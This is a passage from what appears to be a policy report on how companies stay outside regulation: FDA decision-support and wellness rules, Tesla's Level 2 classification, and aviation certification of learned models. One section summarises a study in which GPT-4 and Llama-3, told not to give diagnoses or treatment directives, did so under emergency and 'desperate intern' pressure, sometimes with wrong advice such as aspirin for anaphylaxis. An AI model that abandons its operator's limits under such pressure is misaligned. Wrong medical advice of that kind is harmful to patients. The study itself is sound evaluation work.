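Gottlieb wants the FDA to return to its 2017 to 2019 policy, which would let makers of record systems sell AI tools that inform clinicians without making autonomous decisions, as long as the tools met FDA criteria for design and validation. The agency would then check the tools' performance in real use. *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, also calls the unclear boundary a significant barrier to clinical AI. It says regulated software must go through lengthy clinical trials, which overstates the usual requirement. UpDoc, for example, got its clearance without a clinical study.

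Epic's sepsis model is a hard case for Gottlieb's proposal. It used data already in the record and left the decision to clinicians, so it is the kind of tool he would exempt, yet it spread to hundreds of hospitals before outsiders published a large test of it. His plan would work better only if validation before sale were rigorous, or if someone reliably collected results afterwards. Chang and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals using predictive AI monitored or evaluated at least some models after installing them, but only 58% did so for all or most. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to check their models' accuracy and bias. Under Gottlieb's plan, the hospitals with the fewest specialists would depend most on the maker's own tests.

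Obermeyer proposes that Congress exempt all predictive algorithms, including those that read images and ECGs, but only if they meet standards of performance and safety. Evaluators would test each algorithm on new data that represent the whole population. If someone must check the results before sale, this is a cheaper form of premarket review. The proposal would remove the regulatory reason to build a program that uses blood tests rather than ECGs, because both kinds would face the same evaluation. Such testing would probably also have exposed the weakness of Epic's model, since the Michigan study was a test of this kind.

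The proposal suits predictions that evaluators can compare with what later happened to the patient, but is less suited to a chatbot that suggests five possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. Obermeyer also acknowledges that showing whether patients do better requires a randomised trial, not just accuracy tests. He has an interest in the proposal because he co-founded Dandelion Health, which evaluates heart-related AI with the American Heart Association.

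Corso and colleagues propose public disclosure of decision support software, along with structured talks between industry and the FDA and new guidance. Disclosure would cost companies much less than review and leave useful products on sale. Epic's history partly supports disclosure, since the company revised its model without an FDA order after the Michigan team published its results. But a public list would have shown only that the model existed, and the researchers also needed its scores and the patients' outcomes.

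Companies would also have a reason to stay off the list. If Corso and colleagues are right that some of the software in use is legally a device, a maker that disclosed such software would give the FDA evidence of a violation. The FDA could promise not to act against disclosed products for a fixed period, but it may struggle to make that promise credible because it can withdraw enforcement discretion at any time.

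Since January 2025, a federal rule has required makers of certified record systems to give their customers information about how they developed and tested the predictive tools they supply. The information goes to hospitals rather than the public, and in August 2026 The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* warned that the government was about to weaken its transparency rules. The information also helps only if hospitals use it, and in 2023 fewer than half checked their models for bias.

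In 2017, Shah suggested that the FDA could set minimum safety standards and give companies that meet them a period of protection from competitors, since exempt companies have little reason to share their algorithms. Neither the current exemption nor a disclosure rule rewards companies for coming forward. The protection would also delay cheaper rivals, and a large record-system maker with a head start might gain the most.

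## Health products sold as wellness or general information

The exemption for clinical decision support covers only advice to health professionals, so companies that want to sell to consumers without FDA review usually avoid claims about disease.

The Cures Act removed healthy-lifestyle software from the legal definition of a device, provided it has nothing to do with diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026) extends similar treatment to hardware such as watches through enforcement discretion, if the product has only a wellness purpose and poses little risk. At a town hall on the policy, FDA officials gave the example of a laser sold to rejuvenate skin. The claim is acceptable, but the laser doesn't qualify because it can burn the eyes.

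A qualifying company avoids more than premarket review. The FDA will not check whether it registers the product, follows manufacturing standards or reports injuries.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA used to treat similar measurements differently. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), it accepted blood oxygen readings as wellness but required clearance for blood pressure monitors, and for continuous glucose monitors even when companies sold them for wellness. Since January 2026 it has accepted non-invasive estimates of all three, on conditions. The FDA's examples and explanations show where the line now falls:

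| Product | Can be a wellness product | Falls outside the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Diet app | Says healthy eating may help people live well with type 2 diabetes | Claims to treat diabetes |
| Wristband that estimates blood pressure | Shows validated readings alongside sleep and pulse | Offers the readings for managing high blood pressure |
| Wearable that estimates glucose | Senses without breaking the skin, for nutrition only | Uses microneedles, whatever the claim |
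| Heart rate alert | Says the rate has been high and suggests seeing a doctor | Names a disease or gives the clinical threshold |

Doctors commonly use a resting heart rate of 100 beats a minute as the threshold for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. Under the heart rate rule, a band may alert its wearer at that rate, as long as the message mentions neither the number nor the condition.

The FDA expects companies to validate readings that resemble clinical ones, but it sets no specific requirements for validation. If a company has not published its evidence, the FDA may ask for a summary. Covington points out that companies must also avoid claiming clinical accuracy, which makes it hard to tell customers about a good validation study.

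Covington also notes that the revised guidance does not directly address AI. But FDA officials said at the town hall that software may give wellness advice based on glucose readings from a separate medical device. A company could therefore have a language model suggest meals using data from a cleared sensor, without FDA review. UpDoc, by contrast, needed clearance because its software adjusts insulin.

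### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

The change on blood pressure followed a public dispute between the FDA and WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, over a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure once a day. In May 2025 the company told the FDA that it considered the feature a wellness function and would keep selling it. The FDA replied in July with a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), arguing that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company says about it.

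The agency also cited the company's promise of "medical-grade" insights and its colour-coded gauge showing a target range. WHOOP had published disclaimers, but the FDA judged them ineffective because some customers were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. It worried that a falsely low reading could lead someone with high blood pressure to go without treatment, though it reported no case of this.

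In *Blood Pressure Rising*, the lawyers Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) criticised the FDA's position as aggressive and noted that the US health secretary had told Congress weeks earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, including WHOOP's. In August WHOOP refused to disable its blood pressure feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

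In June 2026, eleven months after the warning, the FDA closed the case. It wrote in *WHOOP, Inc* (2026) that it would not enforce device rules against the feature "as modified", citing its new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling. It did not describe the changes.

WHOOP's conduct fits Calfee and Craswell's analysis, in which a company loses little by operating close to a legal limit if a slight breach has only minor consequences. The FDA threatened seizure and fines, but later relaxed its rule and accepted modifications instead. Other makers may conclude that it is better to launch a product first and argue with the regulator afterwards. Uncertainty about the boundary can explain WHOOP's behaviour only up to May 2025. After that, the company knew the FDA's position and rejected it, although only a court could have settled who was right.

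### Wellness first, review later

A company can also use the wellness category as a first step towards a medical device. Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2022) describe this strategy in *Skating the line between general wellness products and regulated devices*. The company launches a wellness product, gathers users and data, and then decides whether FDA review is worth the cost. If it seeks review, it can keep selling the wellness version alongside the device. Fitbit, for example, got clearance for an ECG function on its watch, while telling customers not to rely on its blood oxygen readings for medical purposes.

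Simon and colleagues, who are legal scholars, see benefits in this. Laboratory tests may not show how well an AI product works in ordinary life, and a start-up with paying users can attract investors before it has to fund a trial. But they also expect more products of uneven quality. Another problem is that a product can change gradually. Epi & Me began as a diary in which people with epilepsy recorded their seizures, and its second version added an algorithm to detect them. If no single update clearly turns an app into a device, the FDA may not act until most of the risk has materialised.

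This strategy resembles the earlier numerical example in which a firm sells a stripped-down product while it waits for better information about review. The displacement is temporary if the firm eventually applies. But Simon and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the strategy and say they do not know the firms' motives, so their article cannot show how many firms eventually apply.

### What became of Happify

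Happify Health, their leading example, did not finish it. By 2021 the New York company had eight years of data from an app that used games and exercises to help people with stress and negative thoughts. It also ran Kopa, a platform without FDA clearance that attracted people with particular medical conditions and gave them information about treatments.

In April 2020, the FDA issued a policy that let companies release computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders without 510(k) clearance during the pandemic emergency. Mattioli (2021) calls the policy unusual. Happify used it in July 2021 to launch Ensemble, a ten-week prescription programme for major depression and generalised anxiety disorder. A chatbot guided patients through the exercises, and doctors could follow their progress on a dashboard. MedCity News' *Happify rolls out digital therapeutic for anxiety, depression under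 temporary FDA guidance* (2021) reports that Happify planned to apply for clearance within 18 to 24 months.

Happify then renamed itself Twill and changed its business. DaMassa's *How Happify Health Became Twill* describes a platform that insurers, employers and drug companies use to connect apps, coaching and telehealth for their members. The FDA had not cleared Ensemble for depression by 2024, when a rival, Rejoyn, became the first app to get that clearance, according to Psychiatric News' *Rejoyn*. In February 2024 DarioHealth, another digital health company, bought Twill for a reported $10 million. More than four million people had used Happify, according to Sharma (2024) in *DarioHealth acquires digital healthcare provider Twill for $10m*.

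Happify started in wellness, moved towards review and apparently stopped partway. It did not give up a reviewed product to sell a wellness one, so this is not displacement in the strict sense. Under the relaxed rule, patients also got access to an unreviewed treatment for depression, which the wellness policy alone would not have allowed.

It may have stopped for commercial reasons. Pear Therapeutics had FDA clearance for Somryst, an insomnia app, and still went bankrupt. BioWorld reported that the court-approved sale of all its assets in May 2023 raised $6.05 million, including $3.9 million for Somryst. A company that watched that sale would have had little reason to pay for a clearance of its own. Regulatory uncertainty may have contributed too, since the FDA had not explained in 2021 what would happen to products like Ensemble when the emergency ended.

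### Chatbots that act like devices

Happify decided what its product was for, whereas users decide what to use a general-purpose chatbot for. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep such a model within the limits of exempt decision support.

The 2024 preprint *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* tested the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. The prompt told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office without FDA authorisation, that it could support a professional's judgement but not replace it, and that it would break the rules if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency.

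The researchers then made three requests in each of five specialties, making each request five times. They first asked about preventive care, and neither model's final answers broke the rules, though Llama-3 began to give specific advice in four runs before replacing it with a refusal. The second request described an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest, sepsis or an opioid overdose. GPT-4 gave device-like advice in all 25 answers and Llama-3 in 13. Finally, the researchers posed as a desperate intern who did not know what to do. GPT-4 broke the rules in 20 answers and Llama-3 in 9.

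Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but their own table of examples seems to contradict this. In it, Llama-3 suggested aspirin for anaphylaxis, a stroke and an opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat anaphylaxis or an opioid overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. GPT-4 gave better advice for the overdose, telling a bystander to call for help, begin resuscitation and give naloxone, the standard antidote.

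Both models are long out of date, and a company could add stronger safeguards than a written instruction. The experiment still shows that a maker's statement about what a model is for may not control what it does. Compliance may not be safe either, because a model that obeyed the prompt might have withheld the advice to give naloxone. The researchers suggest a new kind of FDA authorisation for general decision support that is not tied to one condition, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows the best way to evaluate such a broad product.

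### ChatGPT Health and its disclaimer

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses health records that users upload. The company offers it to help people understand test results, prepare for appointments and explore wellness strategies, and says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a Petrie-Flom Center commentary, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer should not protect OpenAI. People will use the product to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a blemish, and OpenAI acknowledges that users of its original chatbot routinely ask about health. Martin and Peile treat a failure to build guardrails against such use as a design choice that reveals the company's intent.

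The law gives considerable support to the view that a product's intended use depends on more than its label. Under the eCFR rule on intended use, a company's knowledge of an unadvertised use can be evidence of intent. The rule's exception for doctors' new uses of authorised devices does not cover a consumer who asks an unauthorised chatbot about a rash. The FDA's letter to WHOOP also cited customers' behaviour as evidence that the company's disclaimers had failed.

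But the FDA is permitted, not required, to draw this inference. A blood pressure reading has an obvious medical meaning, whereas a conversation about a test result might be ordinary education of the kind health websites have long offered. Martin and Peile answer that a chatbot tailors its reply to the user's records, which is a good reason to treat it differently from a website. They also claim that the FDA should be obliged to act, but they ignore how much freedom the agency has in choosing which products to pursue. Its retreat over WHOOP suggests that it now gives more weight to a company's claims than to what the product measures.

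Some critics worry instead that strict rules would keep useful products from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay access and discourage investment. The Chamber represents the affected companies and wants the FDA not to regulate software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. The heart rate alerts support the critics' view more strongly, since the rule makes companies leave out information that could help users talk to a doctor. The disclaimer may also discourage testing, because if OpenAI published how often ChatGPT Health reached the correct diagnosis, the FDA could cite the figures as evidence of a diagnostic purpose.

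New rules for generative AI devices may not settle the matter, because they would reach ChatGPT Health only if the FDA first decided that it was a device. The FDA's August discussion paper (FDA, 2026) drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups want developers to be responsible for the tools' safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes a growing lack of clarity about wellness chatbots, which the January guidance did not resolve.

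### Evidence, labels and reporting

Researchers know little about whether these products help or harm people. *Effects of a Digital Mental Health Intervention on Perceived Stress and Rumination* summarises randomised trials of Happify, which is among the better studied products. Adults who completed at least two activities a week improved more than a control group in depressive symptoms, anxiety and resilience. That result leaves out people who used the app less, and those who keep using an app may already be more motivated. WHOOP trained its blood pressure model on over 32,000 sleep sessions from more than 11,000 members and says it validated the results against clinical readings, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. The training set's size does not show how often the feature misses high blood pressure.

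Martin and Peile cite cases in which chatbots gave misleading medical advice nearly 50% of the time. Such rates depend heavily on the questions and the model, and this one was not measured on ChatGPT Health. Nobody has a reliable count of injuries from wellness products, partly because the FDA does not enforce injury reporting for them.

For now, the employers and insurers who buy these products often have to judge them. *Digital health tools and point solutions* notes that few wellness products undergo the rigorous studies common for conventional treatments. It also quotes the FDA's warning that coverage by the wellness policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

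Labels could help consumers tell wellness products from authorised devices. When someone asked at the town hall how to do this, officials answered that wellness labels should not claim the product is medical or clinical grade. Few shoppers will notice that a phrase is missing, and WHOOP sold its blood pressure feature on a band called the MG, short for "medical grade". A plain statement that the FDA has not reviewed the product would be more informative. The pandemic policy is a precedent, since it required makers to tell users what to do if their symptoms did not improve.

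Simon and colleagues suggest that the FDA monitor start-ups that plan to seek device status, without reviewing them in advance, and perhaps give companies that declare such a plan more marketing freedom. The FDA would then learn which wellness products were meant to become devices, and could see how many never did.

The FDA could also require companies to publish their validation results, which it now only encourages. It could do this for wearables by making publication a condition of enforcement discretion, but Congress would have to impose the requirement on software that the Cures Act removed from the definition of a device.

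## Driver assistance and the Level 2 classification

A carmaker can avoid some regulation through what it expects of the driver, much as a wellness company can stay outside device regulation through what it claims about its product. If the driver must watch the road at all times, the law generally treats the system as driver assistance, even if the car steers, brakes and turns at junctions by itself.

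The classification comes from J3016, a standard written by SAE International, an engineering standards body. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the legal disputes concern three of them:

| SAE level | Who watches the road | Who responds if something fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, at all times | The driver |
| 3 | The system, while engaged | The driver, when the system asks |
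| 4 | The system, while engaged | The system, for example by stopping on the shoulder |

Engineers call Levels 3 to 5 automated driving. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 work only in the conditions their makers designed them for, such as a motorway in dry weather. The levels do not measure how well a system drives. A Level 4 system can drive badly, and a system that drives for an hour without a mistake is still Level 2 if its maker requires the driver to supervise it.

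### What changes at Level 3

NHTSA approves neither kind of system before sale, so in the United States the distinction matters most in state law. California requires one permit to test an automated car with a safety driver, another to test it without one, and a third to deploy it. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, the maker of an ordinary-sized car must complete 50,000 test miles in each testing phase. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The maker then reports its mileage, collisions, system failures and hard braking to the state. None of these requirements apply to Level 2 systems.

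A driverless testing permit costs only $3,600, according to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). The mileage isn't prohibitive either, since ten cars driving 100 miles a day would finish a phase in 50 days. The safety case probably costs much more. For a company that sells cars to the public, the worst restriction may be that only its employees, contractors and designated drivers are allowed to test an automated car, so it cannot simply send unfinished software to its customers.

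Carmakers objected to the permit system. In October 2024 their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), asked California to leave privately owned automated cars out of the regulations. The DMV kept them in. The request is evidence that the industry saw the permits as a burden on privately owned cars, where Level 3 competes with Level 2.

Legal responsibility also depends on the classification. When a Level 2 car runs a red light, the driver gets the ticket. For automated cars, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that since July 2026, a California police officer who sees one break a traffic law has been able to send a notice to its manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours.

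Courts do not always follow this division in crash lawsuits. The maker of a Level 2 system can argue that the driver should have been watching, but it may still be held partly liable. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which its Autopilot system was engaged, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million in damages.

### What Tesla told California

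Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the best-known case of a disputed Level 2 label. In late 2020 the company began giving selected drivers a beta version that could drive on city streets. That November, it told the DMV that the software could not recognise or respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones or road debris, among other things, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021).

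In December Tesla wrote that even the final release of the city feature would be Level 2, because it did not expect improvements to shift the whole driving task to the system. It also said it would get any necessary permits before releasing features at Level 3 or above to the public. Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* quotes both statements.

According to a California DMV official's notes of a March 2021 call with Tesla, released as public records (California DMV, 2021), the company's pilot had 824 cars, 71 of them driven by people who did not work for Tesla. The company was about to double the pilot's size. The DMV asked about statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the cars would reach Level 5 by the end of the year. A Tesla engineer answered that the statements did not match "engineering reality". The engineer said the cars would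 have to drive one or two million miles per driver intervention to reach a higher level of automation.

In April the DMV replied, noting Tesla's statement that the feature was Level 2 and its promise to seek permits for anything higher. The agency encouraged Tesla to explain the system's limits clearly to customers but did not ask it to apply for a permit.

### The argument from design intent

In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021), William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, argue that the beta was really a Level 3 or 4 system under test. They rely on a passage in J3016 that ties a feature's level to its "production design intent". Under that passage, a Level 4 feature does not become Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it during road tests.

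*Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (JURIST, 2021) looks for Tesla's intent in its marketing, where the company claims its system is designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That describes a Level 4 system. If Tesla expected the driver to take over after a failure, the system would be Level 3, which California also regulates as autonomous.

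Without some rule of this kind, nobody would need the permit for testing with a safety driver, because robotaxi companies begin with a human supervising the car, and that would make it Level 2. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith uses this point against Tesla in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021). He separates a system's functional level, what its developer thinks it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will do. He agrees with Tesla that FSD was functionally driver assistance, but he considers it aspirationally an automated driving system and points out that Tesla was using customers to test it.

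The critics disagree about which rule Tesla broke. Smith treats the customers as Tesla's designated test drivers, to whom the testing rules applied. Widen and Koopman read the DMV's regulations as allowing a designated driver to operate only the manufacturer's cars. On their reading, customers driving their own Teslas were not testing, and Tesla had deployed an automated vehicle without a deployment permit.

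The distinction between Level 2 and Level 4 also matters for safety. In an earlier blog post, Koopman explains that a company testing Level 4 relies on a skilled safety driver to catch mistakes, while a company selling Level 2 must show that its system is acceptably safe with ordinary, sometimes complacent, drivers. The beta put unfinished software in the hands of customers without professional training. Koopman's blog, Safe Autonomy (2021), describes the "Level 2 loophole" as a practice of the vehicle automation industry, not just of Tesla.

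However, design intent is hard to establish. Many carmakers hope to sell self-driving cars one day, and a loose reading of the test could classify ordinary lane-keeping as an experimental programme. In 2016, Smith defended a distinction between Uber's test cars, which were on the road to develop the technology, and Teslas using Autopilot, which were there because their owners wanted to go somewhere. He changed his assessment of Tesla after it adopted the name "Full Self-Driving" and began the beta.

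J3016 also assigns a level to a feature, not to a car or a company. Tesla could therefore intend to build a self-driving car eventually without intending the city-streets feature to become self-driving. Tesla essentially took this position in the December 2020 letter, before these critics published. Electrek's editor accepted the Level 2 label because the driver was still responsible, although he also saw "a company actively trying to avoid being regulated".

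Widen and Koopman suspected that Tesla had chosen its words carefully, and they could not find an unambiguous statement to the DMV that the beta was Level 2. According to the DMV's notes of the March call, Tesla said that it was "at Level 2 currently", which weakens that suspicion. But the notes do not refute the main argument, which is about what Tesla was trying to build rather than what it had built so far.

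### A decision about names

In January 2022 the DMV told a state senator that it was reconsidering its view that FSD fell outside its rules for autonomous vehicles. It cited new software, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and expert opinions, according to Business Insider. Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022) reports that reclassification would have forced Tesla to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control. Tesla later demonstrated the beta to the DMV and tried to exclude outside consultants who had criticised the software, but the department refused to exclude them, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Gave FSD Beta Demo To California DMV*.

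The DMV's formal case against Tesla concerned advertising. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and violated state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

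Tesla complied by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, having already renamed its more advanced product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" (FSD). In February 2026 the DMV confirmed that there would be no suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had gone further in January by discontinuing Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) observes that this steered owners towards FSD, which they now had to rent for $99 a month instead of buying for $8,000. The order was meant to stop exaggerated marketing, but it may have encouraged more drivers to use the more advanced system.

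The decision left open whether Tesla needed a permit, but it relied on the same advertisement that Widen and Koopman had quoted, which promised trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. They had treated this claim as evidence of what Tesla was building, while the DMV treated it as a false description of cars that could not drive themselves. Both can be right, since a car may be unable to drive itself and still be a test version of one that will. But a company that tones down its advertising to comply with the DMV also removes some of the evidence of its design intent.

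### California's new definition

The April 2026 rules adopt much of the critics' argument. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Levels 3 to 5. Having a person monitor the car does not change its status as an autonomous test vehicle. The department can judge a car by demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media stories. The new rules also cite the 2021 edition of J3016, which contains the passage about test drivers. Smith had noted that the edition cited in the earlier regulations lacked it.

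A company can no longer show that its car isn't an automated vehicle under test just by having a driver supervise it. It can still argue that it never designed the feature to drive alone, so applying the stricter boundary requires a judgement about the company's goals. The DMV's announcement of the rules does not name Tesla or any other company.

PrimeVitas AI (2026), a company that wants stricter reporting, told NHTSA in March 2026 that a California official had confirmed that Tesla's "Robotaxi" service there ran on a Level 2 system under a limousine permit. It also said the service had no safety reporting requirements. This is the company's account of the official's remarks, and it is wrong about federal reporting, which covers Level 2 crashes whether or not passengers pay. If the rest is accurate, Tesla was selling rides in a Level 2 service that customers could easily mistake for a driverless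 one.

### Federal crash reports

Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered named companies to report certain crashes that happen while a Level 2 or automated driving system is engaged, or within 30 seconds of its use. It loosened the rules in June 2025. In May 2026 it announced plans to write the order into permanent regulations and published its estimates of the yearly reports, in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026):

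| | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | No report for this reason alone | Report within five days |
| Less serious property damage | No report | Monthly report for many crashes |
| Companies expected to report | 43 | 67 |
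| Expected crash reports a year | 3,704 | 5,425 |

The hospital category covers people taken from the crash for medical treatment. NHTSA expects 2,810 of the 5,425 automated driving reports to fall under the five-day rule and the other 2,615 to be monthly.

These totals cannot show which technology is safer. Companies must report minor crashes for automated driving systems that they need not report for Level 2 systems, and the five-day categories also treat towing differently. Companies also do not report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Millions of cars have Level 2 systems, while automated fleets are much smaller, so crashes per company would not be a meaningful comparison.

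The Level 2 figures are also more likely to omit crashes. An automated car usually records a crash in detail and sends the data to its operator. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and a maker whose cars transmit little data may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. A maker that collects better data can look more dangerous only because it knows about more of its cars' crashes.

The reporting rules give carmakers little reason to prefer Level 2. Based on NHTSA's estimates of the time each report takes, a company with a Level 2 system would spend about 188 hours a year on crash reports and updates, compared with about 166 hours for a company with an automated system. Both amounts are tiny for a carmaker. Publicity may matter more, since automated fleets have to report minor collisions that journalists can find. One commenter asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 from the order, but the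 agency refused because Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations.

### What happened to Level 3

If California's permits were the main obstacle to Level 3 cars, a company with a permit should have gone on to build them. Mercedes-Benz is the best test. German authorities approved its Drive Pilot system in 2021, and Nevada and California allowed it in 2023. The driver could look away from the road only on certain motorways and, in the United States, only in traffic moving at up to 40 miles an hour. BMW began offering a similar system in Germany in 2024.

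In January 2026 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. The company turned instead to a Level 2 system that can drive on city streets under supervision. Reuters had reported in August 2025 that Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had already shelved its first Level 3 programme because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about customer demand.

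Mercedes already knew the route to approval, so its retreat is hard to blame on unclear rules. It had also paid for much of the review, so approval costs can explain the retreat only to the extent that they recur with each new model. Until 2025, drivers were paying extra for a feature that worked only in slow motorway traffic. A Level 2 system that handles an entire journey may be more useful to them, even though they have to watch it.

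Regulation may still have helped make Level 3 unattractive. The UN rule under which Mercedes got its first approval capped such systems at 60 kilometres an hour until a 2023 amendment raised the limit to 130. The rule was clear, but it reduced the product's value during its first years. In December 2024 the German authorities approved a version of Drive Pilot for speeds up to 95 kilometres an hour, and Mercedes began offering it in Germany early in 2025. Mercedes still dropped the system from the updated S-Class a year later.

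Meanwhile, supervised systems have spread, and NHTSA describes Level 2 as increasingly available in new cars from most manufacturers. General Motors and Ford sell Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while cameras check that they are watching the road. General Motors is still pursuing Level 3 as well. In October 2025 it announced a system that would let drivers look away from the road, starting with an electric Cadillac in 2028. It presented the system as a successor to its hands-free one, which suggests that supervised driving can be a step towards automated driving as well as a substitute for it.

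### Rules written for Level 2

Other governments regulate Level 2 directly, so a carmaker gains less from classifying a system that way. UN Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems, took effect in September 2024 in countries that apply it, including those of the EU. A carmaker must get approval before selling such a system, must not exaggerate its abilities when describing it, and must monitor its performance after sale. The car must check that the driver is paying attention and warn a driver who isn't.

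Europe's rule therefore combines a premarket check with the marketing restriction that California needed a case lasting several years to enforce. Drivers may wait longer for useful features as a result. Mercedes dropped Level 3 in Europe too, where its Level 2 systems also need approval, which is a further reason to doubt that it was mainly trying to escape review.

In March 2025, three people died when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed shortly after its driver assistance system had been in control. The following month, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous driving" and tightened control over software updates and tests on customers' cars. Later that year it published draft safety requirements for Level 2 systems, and in December it conditionally approved two Level 3 models for use on specified roads.

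Chinese authorities restricted claims about Level 2 and opened a route to Level 3 within the same year. The stricter treatment of Level 2 probably didn't cause the Level 3 approvals, which were for small, supervised trials of cars that companies had been developing since long before the marketing rules. But China's example does show that a regulator can control driver assistance and allow automation at the same time.

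### An unclear rule or a costly one

Tesla's conduct looks mainly like a response to regulatory burden. It already had a California permit to test automated cars with a driver, so it knew the permit process. It also knew that a Level 3 or 4 classification would have ended the beta in its existing form, because of the restrictions on test drivers. Releasing unfinished software to customers gave Tesla data from many more cars than its own employees could drive, and the Level 2 label let it keep doing so.

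Unclear rules made this strategy easier to defend. California's law did not clearly cover a customer supervising a system that its maker hoped would one day drive itself. Tesla could describe the feature to the DMV as Level 2 and carry on once the department accepted that description. The DMV's letter must have made enforcement look less likely, at least until the department reopened the question in 2022. A clear rule based on design intent would have forced Tesla to change the programme or contest its classification much sooner.

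Whether Tesla relabelled a reviewed use depends on the period. In 2020 the software could not handle roadworks or emergency vehicles, so a driver had to supervise it, and Tesla had no finished Level 4 product to disguise. As such systems improve, drivers intervene less often and may stop paying attention, yet the legal category stays the same. The word "Supervised" then describes the driver's duty rather than a limit on what the software does.

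Tesla's changes in early 2026 followed an order about names and altered the branding and price more than the driving software. California's new definition allows a stronger test because it changes the boundary, while many other states have kept theirs. If makers of supervised city-driving systems begin applying for California permits, or withhold features there that they sell in other states, the rule will have influenced what they deploy. Researchers could start by comparing the software each company offers in California and Texas before and after April 2026.

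## Aviation: certifying assistance before autonomy

American carmakers can sell driver assistance without prior approval, but software that forms part of a certified aircraft needs approval even if it only advises the pilot. Leaving the pilot in charge can reduce the evidence the maker must produce, because a bad suggestion that the pilot can reject usually does less harm than a bad command sent to the controls. A company can avoid civil design review entirely only by selling its software for other uses, such as military aircraft or apps on a pilot's tablet.

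### Why a learned model is hard to certify

Conventional aviation software starts with written requirements. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and measure how much of the code their tests have run. They must justify or remove any code that no requirement explains. An instrument landing system suits this method well because it locates the aircraft relative to the runway by comparing radio signals, using a formula that engineers can write down in advance.

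Daedalean, a Zurich company founded in 2016, built a system that finds the runway with a camera instead. Nobody can write a formula for what a runway looks like in rain, at dusk or beside a similar taxiway, so engineers train a neural network on example images. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why the usual checks then stop working. The requirement is still to find the runway, but the training images supply the detail, and nobody can match an individual weight in the network to one part of the requirement. Test coverage also stops being informative, because every image exercises the whole network to some degree, so a single photograph could achieve 100% coverage.

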